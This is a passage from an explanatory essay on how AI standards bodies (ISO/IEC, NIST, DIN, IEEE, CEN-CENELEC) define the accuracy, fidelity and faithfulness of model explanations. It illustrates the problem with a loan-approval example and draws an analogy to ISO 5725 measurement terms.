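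Standards bodies can undo this work by choosing different terms. Phillips and colleagues at NIST also replaced "black-box" with "closed-box", but in a passage that contrasts such models with interpretable ones. ISO and IEC call this kind of model an "opaque box".

### Requirements that two people can check

In a draft vocabulary for software quality, ISO/IEC explain that communication works best when people understand terms in the same way. This matters more in a standard or a contract than in a research paper, where researchers can define "fidelity" however they like and print the formula beside it. A supplier and an auditor may read the same requirement years apart without speaking to each other.

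Suppose a lender's contract requires explanations with "a fidelity of at least 95%". The supplier offers rule A from the earlier loan example, which approves applicants from zone 1 and matches 950 of the model's 1,000 decisions. The supplier takes fidelity to mean the share of matching decisions and concludes that A passes. An auditor who takes it to mean accuracy about the decision process rejects the rule, because the model never uses the zone. Each has applied the contract correctly under a different definition from the research literature.

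The Directives, Part 2, also allow only verifiable requirements and rule out subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". The requirement "Explanations shall be faithful" has the same fault. To check it, an auditor would need a definition of "faithful", a test method and a threshold.

### A precedent from measurement

ISO has dealt with a similar problem over the word "accuracy" in measurement. ISO 5725-1, first published in 1994, uses "accuracy" to cover both trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to an accepted reference value, and precision is how close the results are to each other.

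For example, two scales weigh a 100-gram object three times. The first shows 103 grams each time, so it is precise but not true. The second shows 97, 100 and 103, so its average is exactly right but its individual readings vary. For a reading *x* and a reference value *r*, the average squared error divides neatly into these two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-r)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[x]-r\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

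The first term on the right measures the lack of trueness, and the second measures the lack of precision. The terms are 9 and 0 for the first scale, and 0 and 6 for the second.

The committee had to change how people used "accuracy". The word had once meant trueness alone, but many readers expected it to cover random error too. Statisticians already called a lack of trueness "bias", but some professionals, including doctors and lawyers, disliked that word, so the committee adopted the more positive "trueness". The Dagstuhl participants likewise objected to the connotations of "faithfulness". A committee could similarly keep one general term for an explanation's accuracy and use separate terms for agreement with the model's outputs and agreement with its process.

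The analogy is limited because trueness requires an accepted reference value, and no complex model has an accepted explanation to serve as one. The two kinds of agreement also can't be added into a total, since no formula combines A's 95% agreement with its mistake about the factor. Despite ISO 5725, many textbooks still use "accuracy" to mean trueness alone and contrast it with precision, using a picture of arrows in a target.

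Translation is another reason to choose terms carefully. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, writes its standards only in English, and national bodies then translate them. Its *Best Practices Guide for IT Vocabulary* describes a group that had defined the term "moniker" but chose another word because some translations were unacceptable.

"Fidelity" and "faithfulness" would cause similar trouble in French, where both are usually translated as *fidélité*. A standard that gave the two words different meanings would need another French term for one of them. *Fidélité* is also already the French term for precision in ISO 5725. LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same loan application can give different explanations. A French auditor who saw a requirement for *fidélité* might reasonably check whether repeated runs agree, rather than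 whether the explanations accurately reflect the model.

### What ISO and IEC have defined

TS 6254 came out in September 2025, and ISO/IEC list it as unavailable in French, so its French translators have not yet had to deal with this problem. In the introduction, ISO/IEC acknowledge a "terminological inconsistency" in the field, but they are referring to "explainability" and "interpretability". They use "explainability" as the umbrella term and warn that some people call the same concept "interpretability".

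ISO/IEC don't choose between fidelity and faithfulness, and neither word is among the 30 terms defined in their specification. The closest is behavioural accuracy, which they define as "adequacy between the outcomes to which the explanation leads and the actual decisions" of the AI system. The definition has the same wording in the March 2025 draft.

This is close to what Craven and Shavlik called fidelity in 1996, so A again scores slightly better than B, the rule with the right factor but the wrong income threshold. But "adequacy" is vaguer than a percentage, and the definition doesn't specify a set of cases. It is also unclear whether "actual decisions" include decisions on inputs a tester has invented. If they do, a tester could expose A by switching every applicant's zone.

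The definition suits explanations that yield an outcome, such as surrogate models. A refusal letter that mentions "length of residence" doesn't predict anyone's result until somebody decides how to use that information. The specification uses a separate term, "simulatability", for whether people can work out the output in their heads from the information given. Lal and Mithal's list of 12,802 rules has perfect behavioural accuracy because it reproduces every answer a network gives, but it has almost no simulatability.

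ISO and IEC do have terms for talking about process, including "decision process" and "behaviour" in the senses described earlier. They also separate two kinds of reasons:

- A rationale for a decision identifies causes as having affected the decision process.
- A justification is sufficient for choosing the decision, with no assumption about what affected the process.

Suppose the income-only model from the loan example refuses someone who earns 30,000 and has an unpaid court debt. The lender's written policy is to refuse anyone with such a debt, but the model receives no information about debts. "Your income is below 50,000" is a correct rationale. "You have an unpaid court debt" is a justification, because it is enough for a refusal under the policy.

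Either sentence can count as an explanation under TS 6254, because ISO and IEC define an explanation as a rationale *or* a justification expressed in a way that people can understand. But a US lender who sent the second sentence would break the rule that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. An explanation in the ISO/IEC sense therefore need not report what the model did.

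It makes sense to demand faithfulness of a rationale, because a rationale makes a claim about the decision process that can be false. A justification makes no such claim, so it can't misreport the process, though an applicant may well mistake it for a rationale. ISO and IEC list "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" among the purposes of explainability. Only a true rationale can serve that purpose, but none of the 30 terms refers to the truth of a rationale.

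ISO and IEC use the word "faithfulness", without defining it, in the clause on what different people want from explanations. There, they discuss users who want to change a decision. Several paths may lead from the input to the output, and an explanation can concentrate on parts of the input that the user controls. They write that such an explanation can favour comprehension and control over "faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system".

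This is the process sense that language researchers took from Jacovi and Goldberg. The Directives, Part 2, call for a definition when a term could be interpreted differently in different contexts, and "faithfulness" is clearly such a term. To define it, the committee would also have had to decide whether leaving something out makes an explanation unfaithful.

Even a defined term can change meaning between documents from the same committee. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 vocabulary for AI, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results. That seems to require rationales, whereas the definition in TS 6254 also allows justifications. ISO and IEC also changed the definition of "transparency", replacing information "made available" to people with information "communicated" to them. A lender who puts a description of its model on an obscure web page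 has made it available but has arguably not communicated it.

### What NIST means by explanation accuracy

NIST's term, "explanation accuracy", is older and broader. Phillips and colleagues made it one of four principles in their 2021 report. In the 2020 draft, according to the legal news site JD Supra, the principle was that an explanation "correctly reflects the system's process for generating the output". In the final version, the explanation correctly reflects the *reason* for the output "and/or" accurately reflects the process.

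The "and/or" lets a short letter count as accurate. If low income caused a refusal, a letter that gives this reason qualifies, even though it doesn't describe how the model combined income with other information. However, the abstract of the final report keeps the draft's wording. An auditor who relied on the abstract could demand an account of the process that the principle itself doesn't require.

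Phillips and colleagues also define "process" more broadly than ISO and IEC do. Their definition includes a system's design and workflow, its documentation, and information about the data its developers used. An accurate description of how a lender collected its training data could therefore meet NIST's principle without explaining why the lender refused a particular applicant, though few researchers would call that a faithful explanation of the decision.

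Phillips and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's work on misleading explanations and conclude that mimicking a model's predictions is not enough for explanation accuracy. But they describe explanation accuracy as "closely related" to research on fidelity, and the tests they review include comparing a surrogate's predictions with the system's outputs. Other tests they review measure how much an explanation changes when someone adds noise to the input, which is closer to measuring precision in the ISO 5725 sense.

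The report could include such different tests because it isn't a standard that a product can pass or fail. It presents the principles as a roadmap for future measurement and notes that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. It also allows the measures to vary with the audience, since a simple explanation may leave out details that only an expert would need.

### German, IEEE and European documents

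The contents list of DIN SPEC 92001-3, DIN's August 2023 guide to explainability, includes "Fidelity and accuracy" among the qualities of explanations (DIN, 2023). The 1995 list for rules extracted from neural networks similarly included accuracy, fidelity and consistency. DIN gives completeness its own heading, whereas the VXAI catalogue merges it into "fidelity".

No one else has to use the guide's term. DIN describes the guide as "not a requirements specification" and lists it under the PAS (publicly available specification) procedure, which lets a small group produce a document without the broad consensus that a full German standard needs.

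A newer German document, DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (August 2026), has headings on what information to provide, to whom and when, but none that mentions the accuracy of explanations. An annex has a section on distinct definitions of transparency, so fidelity and faithfulness aren't the only terms with competing definitions.

In 2024 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that publishes standards, issued IEEE 2894, a guide to the architecture of explainable AI systems. The guide covers evaluation, but it doesn't oblige anyone to adopt a term, because IEEE guides offer suggestions instead of requirements. A separate IEEE project, P2976, aims to set requirements that a system must meet to be recognised as explainable.

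The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted prEN 18229-1, a document on logging, transparency and human oversight, to support the EU's AI Act. The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That phrase emphasizes understanding and doesn't include a term for how accurately an explanation reflects the model.

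| Document | Date | Status | Wording | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST IR 8312 | September 2021 | Report | "Explanation accuracy" | The reason for the output, the process, or both |
| DIN SPEC 92001-3 | August 2023 | Guide | "Fidelity and accuracy" (heading) | A quality of explanations |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | September 2025 | Technical specification | "Behavioural accuracy" (defined) | Agreement with the system's decisions |
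| | | | "Faithfulness" (undefined) | The system's inner workings |

### What one term would fix

A shared term would prevent the dispute between the supplier and the auditor about what the contract requires. If the contract required "behavioural accuracy" in the ISO/IEC sense, both would know that the test compares outcomes with decisions. The auditor could still think this was the wrong property to require, but the lender would have to raise that objection before signing.

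They couldn't tell from the term which inputs to use. Suppose the contract requires a behavioural accuracy of at least 94% on the 1,000 existing applications. A and B both pass. If the contract also requires the same result after someone switches every applicant's zone, only B passes. Adding this condition does more to exclude the misleading explanation than replacing "behavioural accuracy" with "fidelity" or "faithfulness" would.

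Agreeing on one term also wouldn't determine which score to use when scores disagree. A standard can define the general property and specify tests for it separately, much as ISO 5725 defines accuracy in its first part and gives methods for estimating precision and trueness in later ones. Tests for explanations would have to differ by type of explanation, since a test for a surrogate tree doesn't work on a chain of thought.

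### Could a standard come too early?

The main objection to choosing a term now is that a standard could fix its definition before researchers agree on one. A committee defining the property in 2010 would probably have chosen percentage agreement, the established measure at the time. That definition would have suited extracted rules but been little use for the heatmaps, written reasoning and circuits that researchers now evaluate.

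Standards bodies have some protection against this. ISO publishes a technical specification, as it did here, when a subject is still developing or agreement on a full International Standard isn't yet possible. Standards bodies also review their documents. ISO (2026) announced that a single set of procedures for ISO and IEC would take effect on 5 October 2026. According to JISC/JSA (2026), Japan's standards bodies, the new rules give each document a stability date. Before that date, the responsible committee must receive a recommendation to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document, and the review should consider whether the document has become outdated.

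But revising a standard doesn't update every document that cites it. When one ISO document cites a dated edition of another, only that edition applies. TS 6254, for example, cites the AI vocabulary as ISO/IEC 22989:2022. A contract that cited the definition of fidelity in a dated edition could likewise keep that definition after researchers and the committee had both abandoned it.

The objection is stronger against a standard score than against a standard definition. Researchers are still changing the scoring formulas, and a fixed one could favour whichever explanation method resembles it most. The distinction between matching a model's outputs and correctly reporting its process is more stable. It was already visible in Zhou's 2004 remarks, and chains of thought and circuits have only added new cases.

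Waiting also has a drawback, because TS 6254 defines a term for only one side of that difference. Buyers can already use an official definition to ask for behavioural accuracy, which A satisfies on ordinary applications. But a buyer who wants to know whether the explanation identifies the factors the model used has to write their own definition.
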